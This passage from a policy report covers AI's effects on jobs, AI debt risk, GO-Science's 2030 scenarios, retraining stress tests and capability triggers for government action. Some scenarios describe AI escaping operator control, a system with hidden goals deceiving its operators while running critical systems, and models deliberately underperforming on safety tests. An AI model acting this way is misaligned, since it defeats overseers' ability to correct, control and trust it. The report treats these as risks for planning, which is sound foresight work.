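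Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, both in jobs that are more exposed to AI and less likely to benefit from it, and in other jobs. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported in November that another Statistics Canada study suggested AI was not necessarily to blame for young people's difficulty in finding work. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' report on the same study. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* mentions trade disputes and weak consumer confidence as other possible causes, and cites Statistics Canada's finding that almost 90 per cent of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment.

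### Why the results differ

These studies measure different things, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 young workers, and each year 30,000 join and 30,000 leave. If hiring falls by a fifth, 6,000 fewer people join, and employment drops by 6 per cent in the first year. If departures also fall by 6,000, employment doesn't change. The fall in French hiring is therefore consistent with finding no clear fall in total employment.

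Averages across all ages also hide a problem that mostly affects people in their early twenties. The American sample may exaggerate the problem, because large companies and occupations exposed to AI make up a larger share of ADP's data than of the American economy. National surveys show a smaller gap.

Studies that compare companies tend to be more optimistic about AI's effect on jobs than studies that compare occupations. In *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?*, Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026) used a survey of 4,968 firms in twelve euro-area countries and found that manufacturing and service firms with higher AI use expected faster employment growth. But a company may buy AI because it is already growing, and it may take customers from a rival that then cuts jobs. A study of the whole occupation includes the rival's job losses, while the growing company's survey answers do not.

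Canada may also differ from other countries, or the effect there may be too small to see yet. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

### Which figures would change first

The American and French results both suggest that the earliest sign would be a fall in hiring of young people in exposed occupations, with redundancies coming later, if at all. Officials should also track how quickly unemployed people from exposed occupations find work, because the displacement model is most sensitive to this input and most often lacks data on it. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019 because people there had more difficulty finding jobs, while workers lost or left jobs at about the same rate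 as in other occupations. Generative AI can't explain all of a rise that began in 2019, but updating these figures monthly would show whether finding work was getting harder.

A spread of the gap to workers in their late twenties and thirties would be a sign of something broader than a bad market for graduates, as would output rising while employment falls. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, already sees the second pattern in computer programming in both France and the United States.

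Job advertisements are a less reliable guide than payroll records, which are available within weeks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI can lead employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them. A government whose tax records include each employee's age and occupation could produce the equivalent of the American figures for its whole workforce.

### Stress-testing the money behind AI

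In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It also said share prices looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

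Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company, the AI company spends the money renting computers from a cloud company, and the cloud company borrows to buy the chipmaker's chips. All three report healthy sales. If the AI company can't find enough paying customers, all three lose income at once, so a bank that lent to each of them has spread its risk much less than it thinks.

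Regulators use stress tests to look for weaknesses of this kind. They write a severe but plausible scenario, with figures for share prices, interest rates and unemployment. Each bank then estimates how much it would lose, and the regulator checks whether the bank would have enough capital left. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything.

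Suppose a bank has £400 billion of risk-weighted assets and must keep capital of at least 10 per cent of that, or £40 billion. In the scenario, AI profits are lower than expected, share prices halve, and some data-centre owners can't repay their loans.

| | £ billion | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 56 | 14% |
| Ordinary profit during the scenario | +4 | |
| Losses on £20 billion lent to data-centre owners | −3 | |
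| Losses on other loans and investments | −10 | |
| Capital at the end | 47 | 11.75% |
| Losses on £30 billion lent to funds that financed the same data centres | −9 | |
| Capital once the regulator includes the funds | 38 | 9.5% |

A bank that lends to funds may pass a stress test, then fail once the regulator asks where the funds put the money. A harsher scenario might miss this problem, because the bank would still class its loans to the funds as safe. An AI stress test therefore has to begin by tracing who owes money to whom, including lenders outside the banking system. The Bank of England has some experience of this. Its system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, covered insurers, pension funds and hedge funds as well as banks, though it studied a shock to bond and other financial markets rather than to AI.

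### What a fall in AI investment would cost

A fall in AI investment would also affect people who own no AI shares. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The gain is small for such a large boom because most of the money is spent on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom, the gain was about 0.6 per cent. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

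If construction stopped and share prices returned to where they were before the boom, a first estimate of the cost to the United States would be that same 0.6 per cent of GDP. Much of the lost spending on chips and servers would hurt the countries that export them. The estimate leaves out bank losses and the caution of companies and households after a crash, so the true cost could be considerably higher. Insee expects that a sharp correction would have a major impact on the American economy. It also reports the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) view that, judging by share prices relative to companies' earnings, the AI boom carries less risk of a bubble than the dot-com boom around 2000 did. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because it is based on share prices and the Bank of England's warning was largely about debt.

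A finance ministry should model a financial crash separately from job displacement because the remedies differ. After a crash, lower interest rates and public spending can replace some of the missing demand. They do less for a translator who needs a different occupation because customers have switched to AI.

### Official work so far

Official bodies have described these risks more than they have quantified them. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), by DG Trésor, the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, says that AI could replace workers whose tasks it can automate, but could also raise demand for labour by making other workers more productive. It concludes that studies can't yet determine the net effect, because adoption is modest and too little time has passed. It finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and information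 technology, and says that the state will need to help affected workers change occupation.

In April 2026, the French parliament held a hearing on whether anyone could anticipate AI's effects on employment (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 62*, 2026). The witnesses included a forecaster from Unédic, which runs the country's unemployment insurance. Unédic is a sensible body to ask because it has to budget for claims even when economists disagree.

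The British government has a Future of Work Unit and plans an AI Economics Institute, and the White House's AI task force is also working on AI's effects on jobs. The most useful thing the British bodies could produce is a model of job displacement with a published range for each input, updated every quarter. The Treasury could use the results in its tax and benefit forecasts, and outsiders could see which inputs people disagree about.

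### Slow adjustment or rapid transformation

Economists who expect slow adjustment think AI will do a small share of the economy's work for many years. Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would affect about 4.6 per cent of tasks, measured by value, within ten years and cut their cost by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7 per cent over the decade. A Banque de France speech cites a higher but still modest estimate by Cerutti and colleagues that AI would add 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points to world growth each year, making the world economy 1 to 4 per cent larger after ten years. According to the speech, AI is one structural change among several, like climate change or an ageing population, and does not yet give the central bank a reason to change how it responds to the economy.

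Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that if AI could substitute for people across most work, companies could add AI workers as fast as they could build the computers to run them, and the economy might grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They found this plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

The disagreement is largely about how much work AI will be able to do. Suppose AI does a share s of all tasks at no cost, and people move to the remaining tasks. Output per worker is then multiplied by 1 / (1 − s). It rises by about 5 per cent if s is 5 per cent, doubles if s is 50 per cent, and increases tenfold if s is 90 per cent. A small difference in s therefore matters much more when s is high. The calculation assumes that displaced people find work in the remaining tasks, which may not happen if AI learns to do those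 tasks next.

So far, the economic data support slow adjustment. Most firms that use AI have yet to see productivity gains, and total employment has held up. But Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks now looks too low, because he was writing about much weaker systems and AI's abilities have since grown faster than most forecasters expected. A finance ministry could reasonably base next year's budget on slow adjustment, but it should also test any system that takes years to change against the one-year row of the displacement table. If displaced workers took nine months to find work, a benefits office would have to support 0.18 million extra people at the peak if displacement were spread over ten years, and 1.8 million if it happened in one. The office couldn't hire and train enough staff for the larger number after claims began arriving.

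## Building a set of scenarios

A threat model covers one kind of harm at a time, but ministers have to make policy knowing that cheap cyberattacks, a fall in AI share prices and a shortage of entry-level jobs might all happen at once, or not at all. Planners use scenarios to combine such possibilities into a few complete futures. GO-Science's scenarios are a good example because it has explained in unusual detail how it built them.

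### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first set of scenarios quickly, to have it ready for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. After consulting more than 70 experts, it chose five critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome but whose course is unknown. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) lists them as capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and the geopolitical context. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 combinations.

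Thirty-two stories would be too many for most readers, and some of them would make no sense. GO-Science removed the incoherent ones with morphological analysis, in which planners check every pair of outcomes and discard any combination containing two that contradict each other.

A smaller example has three uncertainties: whether AI progress is slow or fast, whether businesses use AI little or a lot, and whether few or many people lose their jobs to it. That makes eight combinations and twelve pairs of outcomes to check. One pair, low business use and many job losses, is plainly contradictory, because AI can't have replaced many workers if businesses hardly use it.

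| AI progress | Business use | Jobs lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Low | Few | Keep |
| Slow | Low | Many | Discard |
| Slow | High | Few | Keep |
| Slow | High | Many | Doubtful |
| Fast | Low | Few | Keep |
| Fast | Low | Many | Discard |
| Fast | High | Few | Keep |
| Fast | High | Many | Keep |

The doubtful row is a matter of judgement. One analyst might say that AI which improves slowly can't replace many people. Another might reply that AI can already do a lot of routine office work, and that companies just need a few years to reorganise around it. One of GO-Science's current scenarios combines slow progress with considerable layoffs, so the first analyst would have rejected it.

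When there are many uncertainties, checking pairs of answers takes much less work than checking every full combination. CFG used nine yes-or-no questions, which make 512 combinations but only 144 pairs. One pair it ruled out was an arms race between the United States and China while AI can't yet greatly speed up AI research. CFG reasoned that governments would not treat AI as a top security priority until AI could do that. Ruling out this pair removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The decision rests on a guess about politics that may be wrong, since governments have started arms races over weapons that turned out to matter less than they feared.

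Checking pairs does not catch every contradiction. CFG also discarded worlds in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone else, the United States is less than a year ahead of China, and there is no international agreement on AI. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

CFG left out some futures that it considered plausible, such as one with powerful open-weight models that nobody misuses on a large scale. It wanted to keep the set small and thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers. That choice is reasonable, but it means readers can't judge how likely misuse is by counting the scenarios that contain it.

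GO-Science's consistency check left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, rather than most likely.

### The five scenarios of June 2026

For the 2026 update, the Government Office for Science worked with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because the old set had mixed up how widely people use AI with how AI affects their jobs. It also scored every uncertainty from 1 to 5. It kept many of the earlier themes, rewrote all the stories and added a new one, rather than starting again from the 15,625 possible combinations of scores.

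| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford good models. The scores are relative to what GO-Science thought plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use. The scores are also rough, and an annex to the report gives Slow Burn a 2 for access where the main text gives it a 3.

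The capability scores correspond to three trajectories. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off.

In Slow Burn, AI companies run short of computing power and good data after 2028, and a fall in the AI market that year holds back the wider economy for a while. Many organisations use AI but don't let it do much unsupervised, because of legal liability, unreliability and public hostility. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but the best open-weight models have nearly caught up with the closed ones. Businesses and criminals both get cheap AI. Some systems escape their operators' control and cause service outages. Firms in finance, technology and professional services lay off junior staff.

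In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker can. People still check most of its work, partly because the law requires it and customers demand it, and partly because there are not enough computers to automate everything. Unemployment stays stable and wages rise. In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is equally capable from 2029, but two American companies control almost all of it. Employers automate quickly, only half of displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit goes abroad.

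In Take-Off, AI automates AI research and soon outperforms human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The American government and its leading companies form a partnership that controls the best systems. The most capable system has picked up hidden goals in training and deceives its operators, who have put it in charge of critical systems because they are racing China.

The first four scenarios work well as two matched pairs. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same AI but very different economies, so an official who compares them can see how much depends on who owns the technology and how employers use it. Take-Off has no matching scenario in which progress takes off while people stay in control, so a reader can't tell which of its dangers come from very capable AI and which come from the arms race.

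### Why they contain no British policy and no probabilities

The Government Office for Science left British government policy out of the scenarios so that departments could test policies against them. If a scenario already included a successful retraining programme, departments couldn't use it to find out whether the country needed one. Leaving policy out also makes every future look worse than it probably would be. The office conceded in its first set of scenarios that it was implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030, and it deliberately included no largely benign scenario.

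Keeping policy out of scenarios is harder than it sounds. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, including Britain, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. The scenario therefore assumes that a British foreign policy has succeeded, so a department can't use it to test a proposal for such standards.

GO-Science also left out likelihoods. CFG considered assigning them but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there. A simpler reason to leave them out is that a detailed story is very unlikely to come true in every particular. If each of six features independently had an even chance of turning out as described, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64.

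Probabilities make more sense for the three capability trajectories, which together cover most of what could happen, than for individual scenarios. A standing forecasting team could publish the chance that progress slows, continues or takes off without assigning a probability to any scenario. GO-Science would keep the benefits of leaving its scenarios unranked, and the Treasury would have probabilities to use in budgeting.

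### Other ways to build a set

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* places its five scenarios on two axes: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or many compete. The nine questions underlie these axes, but readers only have to remember the axes. Each scenario has two endings. In Plateau, for instance, the leading company makes a last, very expensive attempt to train a better model in 2027. In one ending, the model disappoints, investors leave, and society gets used to modest, useful AI. In the other, the model works, a rival releases a similar one openly, and hackers remove its safeguards. Because the two endings share a beginning, planners can see which event separates them, which helps identify moments when a government would have to make a decision.

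Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report for American policymakers. They assumed that AI able to do any intellectual task is possible and would transform the world. They then combined two ways of developing it, centralised and decentralised, with four outcomes: the technology strengthens the United States, strengthens its rivals, weakens both, or stops being developed. This gave them eight scenarios, which they revised after 26 interviews. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable.

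A foreign or defence ministry could use these worlds to plan what it would do if an adversary developed advanced AI first, though a finance ministry would find little use for them. They are less useful for exploring how AI might change the balance of power, because the analysts set that outcome in advance as one of the axes.

Canada's Privy Council Office and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), held a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 with about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe its method in *AI National Security Scenarios*. They combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, then selected five of the 30 combinations. They favoured extreme cases because governments neglect them, and argued that even a 5 per cent chance of human-level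 or superhuman AI within five years would be too large to ignore.

In two of CIGI's scenarios, people can control superhuman AI, and either one power or several hold it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think such control is highly unlikely, but included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. These scenarios let readers separate the danger of uncontrollable AI from the danger of what people might do with AI they control, a comparison that GO-Science's set doesn't allow.

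A single long narrative has to explain how each event leads to the next, whereas a two-page scenario can jump straight to 2030. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one story of rapid progress with two endings, a slowdown and a race, and its stated aim is predictive accuracy. Readers can also compare its dated predictions with what happens, as people did when AI systems missed the programming score it had predicted for August 2025. But the two endings share most of the story that leads to them, so a policy that works in *AI 2027* has been tested against little more than one scenario.

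All these sets give a prominent place to AI that speeds up its own development, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the groups behind them overlap. CFG's group of 20 outside experts included two of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a senior figure from the RAND centre behind the eight worlds, and two people who also advised GO-Science. CFG excluded anyone employed in the AI industry, while GO-Science's reviewers included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. Company researchers know the most but also have the most to gain, so neither choice is obviously right.

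### Stress-testing a retraining programme

In a policy stress test, officials check one proposal against each scenario, asking whether it would still work and who would lose out. They then look for changes that would help in several scenarios.

Suppose the Treasury offers £720 million a year to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. A six-month course in supervising AI systems costs £8,000 a person, so the money pays for 90,000 places. The scheme's success depends on how many people get a job who would not have found one without the course.

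The scenarios suggest very different answers. In Slow Burn, few workers are displaced, and there are few new jobs for the course to lead to. In Open Frontier, most displaced people find work anyway, though often for less money. The course fits Augmented Growth best, because companies there hire people to install and oversee AI. In Transformation Economy, the new jobs need manual skill, physical presence or human contact, and the course doesn't prepare people for them. In Take-Off, employers have little use for a supervisor who can't follow what the AI is doing.

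An alternative is a flexible programme in which colleges choose subjects each year, including care and construction, based on local vacancies. It costs £9,000 a person, so the same budget pays for 80,000 places. The table assumes that every place is filled and uses invented figures for how many percentage points each course adds to a person's chance of finding work.

| Scenario | AI course: rise in chance | AI course: extra people in work | Flexible course: rise in chance | Flexible course: extra people in work |
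|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 5 | 4,500 | 5 | 4,000 |
| Open Frontier | 10 | 9,000 | 10 | 8,000 |
| Augmented Growth | 20 | 18,000 | 18 | 14,400 |
| Transformation Economy | 5 | 4,500 | 15 | 12,000 |
| Take-Off | 1 | 900 | 10 | 8,000 |

In Augmented Growth, the AI course costs £40,000 for each extra person in work. If a person out of work costs the state £20,000 a year, as in the earlier example, the state recovers the £40,000 in two years. In Take-Off, the cost is £800,000, which would take 40 years to recover. The flexible course does slightly worse in three scenarios and much better in the other two.

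The test also shows that neither course could do much in a bad year. If 800,000 people lost their jobs and only half found new ones, 400,000 would still be out of work, and the flexible course would help 12,000 of them. The real effect may be even smaller, because some graduates would take jobs that other displaced people would otherwise have got. The government would mainly need a way to support people's incomes while income tax receipts were falling.

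Jobs disappear suddenly from 2029 in both the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. If colleges need two years to recruit tutors for new subjects, they have to start in 2027, before anyone knows which scenario is coming. Writing contracts now that let colleges change subjects later would cost little and help in most of these scenarios.

GO-Science suggests two other exercises. In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the other, they add a shock to a scenario, such as the discovery that nobody can test a general-purpose system well enough to certify it as safe, and check whether the policy would still work.

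### How the set has aged

GO-Science published its update on 15 June 2026. In the scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI systems in 2030 are still "limited at producing novel insights". But on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

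In mathematics at least, AI has already passed the bottom of the capability axis. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for 167 years, is a novel insight by any ordinary standard, even though Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both scenarios do allow AI to outperform experts in fields where answers are easy to verify, and a computer can check a proof. But the Government Office for Science gives software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as examples of those fields in the slow trajectory, and mentions mathematics only in the middle one. Slow Burn looks especially odd because its progress doesn't slow until after 2028, so two more years of improvement would lead to AI that is worse at mathematics than today's.

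The middle trajectory is also becoming outdated. In it, AI in 2030 can complete software and other easily checked tasks that take a person a month or longer. METR's latest measurement was reportedly about a working week, which is roughly two doublings short of a working month. Models would reach a working month in the summer of 2027 if task length doubles every 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if it doubles every seven months, as it did before.

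GO-Science should therefore raise the lower end of the axis. A new score of 1 might describe AI that makes major discoveries where a computer can check the result, but remains unreliable at open-ended work such as negotiating or setting strategy. Progress could still slow down, but from a much higher level.

Much else in the two scenarios still holds, because it never depended on AI being weak. Companies can hold back from using a highly capable system if they are liable for its mistakes. A fall in AI shares is, if anything, easier to imagine after the Bank of England's warning in November. Open Frontier's account of criminals using downloadable models fits the recent evidence on cyberattacks fairly well, even though the best open models still trail the closed ones by some months.

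Other sets of scenarios have had similar trouble. In CFG's Plateau scenario, progress has flattened by late 2026 even though companies are training models with well over 10^27 operations. Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models took less than a tenth of that, and they still improved. CFG also has hackers stripping the safeguards from a capable open model in December 2027, but researchers could already do this in 2026. In CIGI's slowest scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025, a level that AI passed within a year.

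Simply deleting the slow scenarios would be a mistake. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted GO-Science's set, it assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That assumption now looks far-sighted, but all three scenarios score 4 or 5 for adoption, so the department's set leaves out a future in which excellent AI exists and hospitals barely use it.

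Every scenario in GO-Science's full set with a capability score of 3 or more also has high adoption. GO-Science acknowledges that capable AI could coexist with low adoption, but it didn't write a scenario where that happens. That combination most resembles the end of 2026, when AI is proving famous theorems but most firms that use it still see no productivity gains. GO-Science should make it the next scenario it writes.

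### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Departments use the GO-Science scenarios widely, which shows that officials like them but doesn't show that the scenarios improve their decisions. Most research measures what people think after an exercise. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker found that people who had worked with scenarios gave wider ranges when they estimated uncertain quantities, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Meissner and Wulf found that management students who did a full scenario exercise made better decisions and were less influenced by how a choice was worded.

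These results are encouraging but modest. Students in an experiment don't face the budgetary and political pressures that government officials do. Finding out whether scenarios lead to better policy would require studying many governments, including a comparison group, for decades, so the evidence on outcomes is mostly case histories such as Shell's. Results from one exercise also may not carry over to another. CFG cites a literature review which found that foresight for technology policy has no standard method.

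There is also evidence that detailed scenarios can distort estimates of probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test of professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. A break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high. The detail about Poland made the break easier to imagine. Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who imagined many detailed possibilities gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

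Take-Off could easily seem likelier than it is. It requires AI to automate its own research, a system to acquire hidden goals, its operators to miss them, and governments to give it control of critical systems. If each step had a 50 per cent chance once the previous one had happened, all four would have about a 6 per cent chance of happening. Readers who remember the leaked memo about the system's escape attempt may well think the scenario likelier than that. Even a title can mislead. In November 2025, a note appeared on the *AI 2027* website explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year for human-level AI, and that nobody knew the exact date.

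Officials can, with fairly little effort, avoid being swayed too much by vivid scenarios. Before reading them, they can write down how likely they think each main event is, and afterwards explain any change in their estimates. They should also read contrasting scenarios together, since a vivid account of job losses will sway them less beside an equally vivid account of a boom.

A harder problem is that scenarios without weights don't show a minister which policy to choose when policies conflict. In the retraining example, the AI course does better in three of the five scenarios, but the flexible course does better on average, putting about 9,300 extra people in work against 7,400. However, a simple average gives the slow trajectory a weight of 40 per cent and Take-Off 20 per cent only because GO-Science happened to write two scenarios for the first and one for the second.

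It is better to work out how likely a future would have to be to change the decision, as in the stolen-model example. If the only possible futures are Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the flexible course produces 3,600 fewer jobs in the first and 7,500 more in the second, so it is the better choice if Transformation Economy has more than about a one in three chance. If a policy is the best choice in all five scenarios, ministers don't need a probability.

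## Setting decision points before an emergency

Scenarios can show that a policy works in one future and fails in another, but ministers have to choose a policy before they know which future they will get. They can start with one that suits present conditions if they also decide in advance what would make them change it. To do that, officials look for the point at which the policy will stop meeting its goal and the point after which an alternative will be unavailable.

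### From a Dutch lake to open-weight models

Dutch water planners look for decision points with a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues tested it on the IJsselmeer in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). The IJsselmeer is a large lake, separated from the sea by a dam, that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They defined success as having no floods over the next 100 years and a water shortage no more than about once a decade. Then they estimated how long each measure would meet both targets.

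A measure reaches its tipping point when it no longer meets the goal, and its sell-by date is when planners expect that to happen. The existing plan would last about 30 years, and improvements to it would add about ten. Raising the lake level by 10 centimetres, which needs no new infrastructure, would be enough until the 2050s, while raising it by 1.1 metres would be enough beyond 2100. Planners draw the results like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and stations show where planners can change to another line.

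Some choices rule out others. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise with it and build up the dikes, so that surplus water still drains out by gravity. Or they could keep the lake at its present level and install very large pumps, but then they couldn't store more water by raising it. They could also lose the option of a higher lake by letting people build houses too close to the water. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore suggest planning rules to keep the land clear now, although nobody needs the higher level before about 2080.

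The dates depend heavily on the goal. Newer model runs showed that the map suited a stricter goal of one shortage in 100 years. If the goal were one shortage in ten years, the existing plan would last about 50 years instead of 30. Haasnoot and colleagues complain that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to say when a policy has failed. Their case is a simplified illustration that relies partly on expert judgement, but the Dutch government's flood programme has since included the method in its guidance.

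The same reasoning applies to open-weight AI models. Suppose Britain lets developers publish weights freely, but wants defenders to have a closed model for at least six months before criminals can download an equally capable open one. AISI's latest comparison implies a gap of about five months, so the policy no longer meets that goal. It would still meet a goal of three months. The table sets out a simple map, with invented times for putting each measure in place.

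| Measure | Tipping point | Time to put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish weights freely | Defenders get less than six months' head start | None |
| Developers give security teams early access before publishing | A developer refuses, or fixes take longer than the early access lasts | 3 months |
| Developers offer the most dangerous models only through their own services | A developer abroad publishes an equally capable model | 18 months |
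| Hospitals, councils and utilities install fixes within days | Attackers exploit flaws faster than anyone can fix them | 5 years |

The third measure might last only a few months, because the best open-weight models come from China and British law doesn't bind their developers. The fourth takes longest and every route on the map eventually leads to it, so it makes sense to start on it first. Unlike raising a lake, publishing a model's weights can't be reversed, because the government can't recall the copies people have made. Any decision about a particular model therefore has to come before its release.

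### The parts of a usable trigger

A trigger is a pre-agreed level of a signpost at which a named body takes a named action. Suppose the danger is that criminals can download a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself. A bad trigger would read: "If AI models develop significant and sophisticated cyber capabilities, the government will consider appropriate measures." The table compares it with a better one.

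| Part | Bad trigger | Good trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "Sophisticated" capabilities | Complete takeovers of a simulated, actively defended network by a model working alone |
| Who measures | Nobody in particular | AISI, within two weeks of any release of weights |
| Level | "Significant" | 3 successes in 10 attempts |
| Who acts | "The government" | The head of the NCSC, within two days |
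| Power | None | An order, under a law already in force, that essential services install urgent fixes within three days |
| End | None | After 90 days, unless ministers renew the order and publish their reasons |

Even the good trigger can give the wrong result. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would score at least 3 out of 10 by luck in about 7 per cent of tests, and one that succeeds half the time would score below 3 in about 5 per cent. More attempts would make both errors rarer. A long run on AISI's range has cost about $85, so 100 attempts would cost only about $8,500.

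The trigger should also specify what to compare the model with. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most AI companies compare a new model with existing AI rather than with what people can do without AI. Suppose each new model raises attackers' success rate by 20 per cent, and a company acts only on a rise of 50 per cent over the previous model. The company would never act, even though the success rate would be about two and a half times as high after five models. The paper also criticises thresholds that don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert.

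Lawmakers have often chosen measures because they are easy to check. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples that count the operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. The Claude models of 2026 showed that this count is now a poor guide to what a model can do. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting at the US Capitol preferred signposts tied to real activities, such as whether AI can automate research and development.

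Those are harder to test, and METR describes the research abilities of AI models as "getting harder to measure". A trigger therefore needs a rule for what to do when a measurement fails. In the example, the NCSC could treat the level as reached if AISI can't finish its tests within two weeks, or finds signs that the model deliberately underperformed.

### How early the trigger has to be

Responses take time. The flood defences that the Dutch began after the disaster of 1953 took about half a century to finish, according to Climate Change Post. If a capability doubles every d months and the response takes L months, the capability will double L/d times before the response is ready. So:

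trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(L/d)

With a doubling time of four months, 4.5 doublings occur in the 18 months a law takes, an increase of about 23 times (2^4.5). The trigger must therefore be at about 1/23 of the danger level. For a power that is ready in six months, only 1.5 doublings occur, so the trigger can be at about a third of the danger level. The table gives the trigger as a share of the danger level for other cases.

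| Time to respond | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 89% | 92% | 95% |
| 6 months | 25% | 35% | 55% |
| 18 months | 1.6% | 4.4% | 17% |

Suppose officials think the danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. The trigger for the 18-month law is then 7.4 hours, which models passed early in 2026. If task length keeps doubling every four months, models will reach a working month in about July 2027, and a law Parliament started on now would be about ten months late. The trigger for the six-month power is 59 hours, which models would reach in early 2027, so the government could still use that power.

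The response time should include the delay before officials learn of the capability. If companies use a model internally for two months and testing takes another month, the total response time for the six-month power is nine months, and its trigger falls from 35 to 21 per cent of the danger level.

Officials also need to recalculate their triggers when the pace of AI progress changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Suppose a government assumes a doubling time of seven months and starts work on a law that takes 18 months to complete when AI reaches 17 per cent of the danger level. If the real doubling time is four months, AI will reach the danger level after about ten months, when the law is little more than half finished.

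Sudden jumps are harder to allow for. The online essay *Over eight months of progress in two* analysed one such jump, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, though a commenter noted that another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend. A jump of that size removes six months of warning. For the six-month power to be ready in time despite such a jump, its trigger would have to be set at about an eighth of the danger level.

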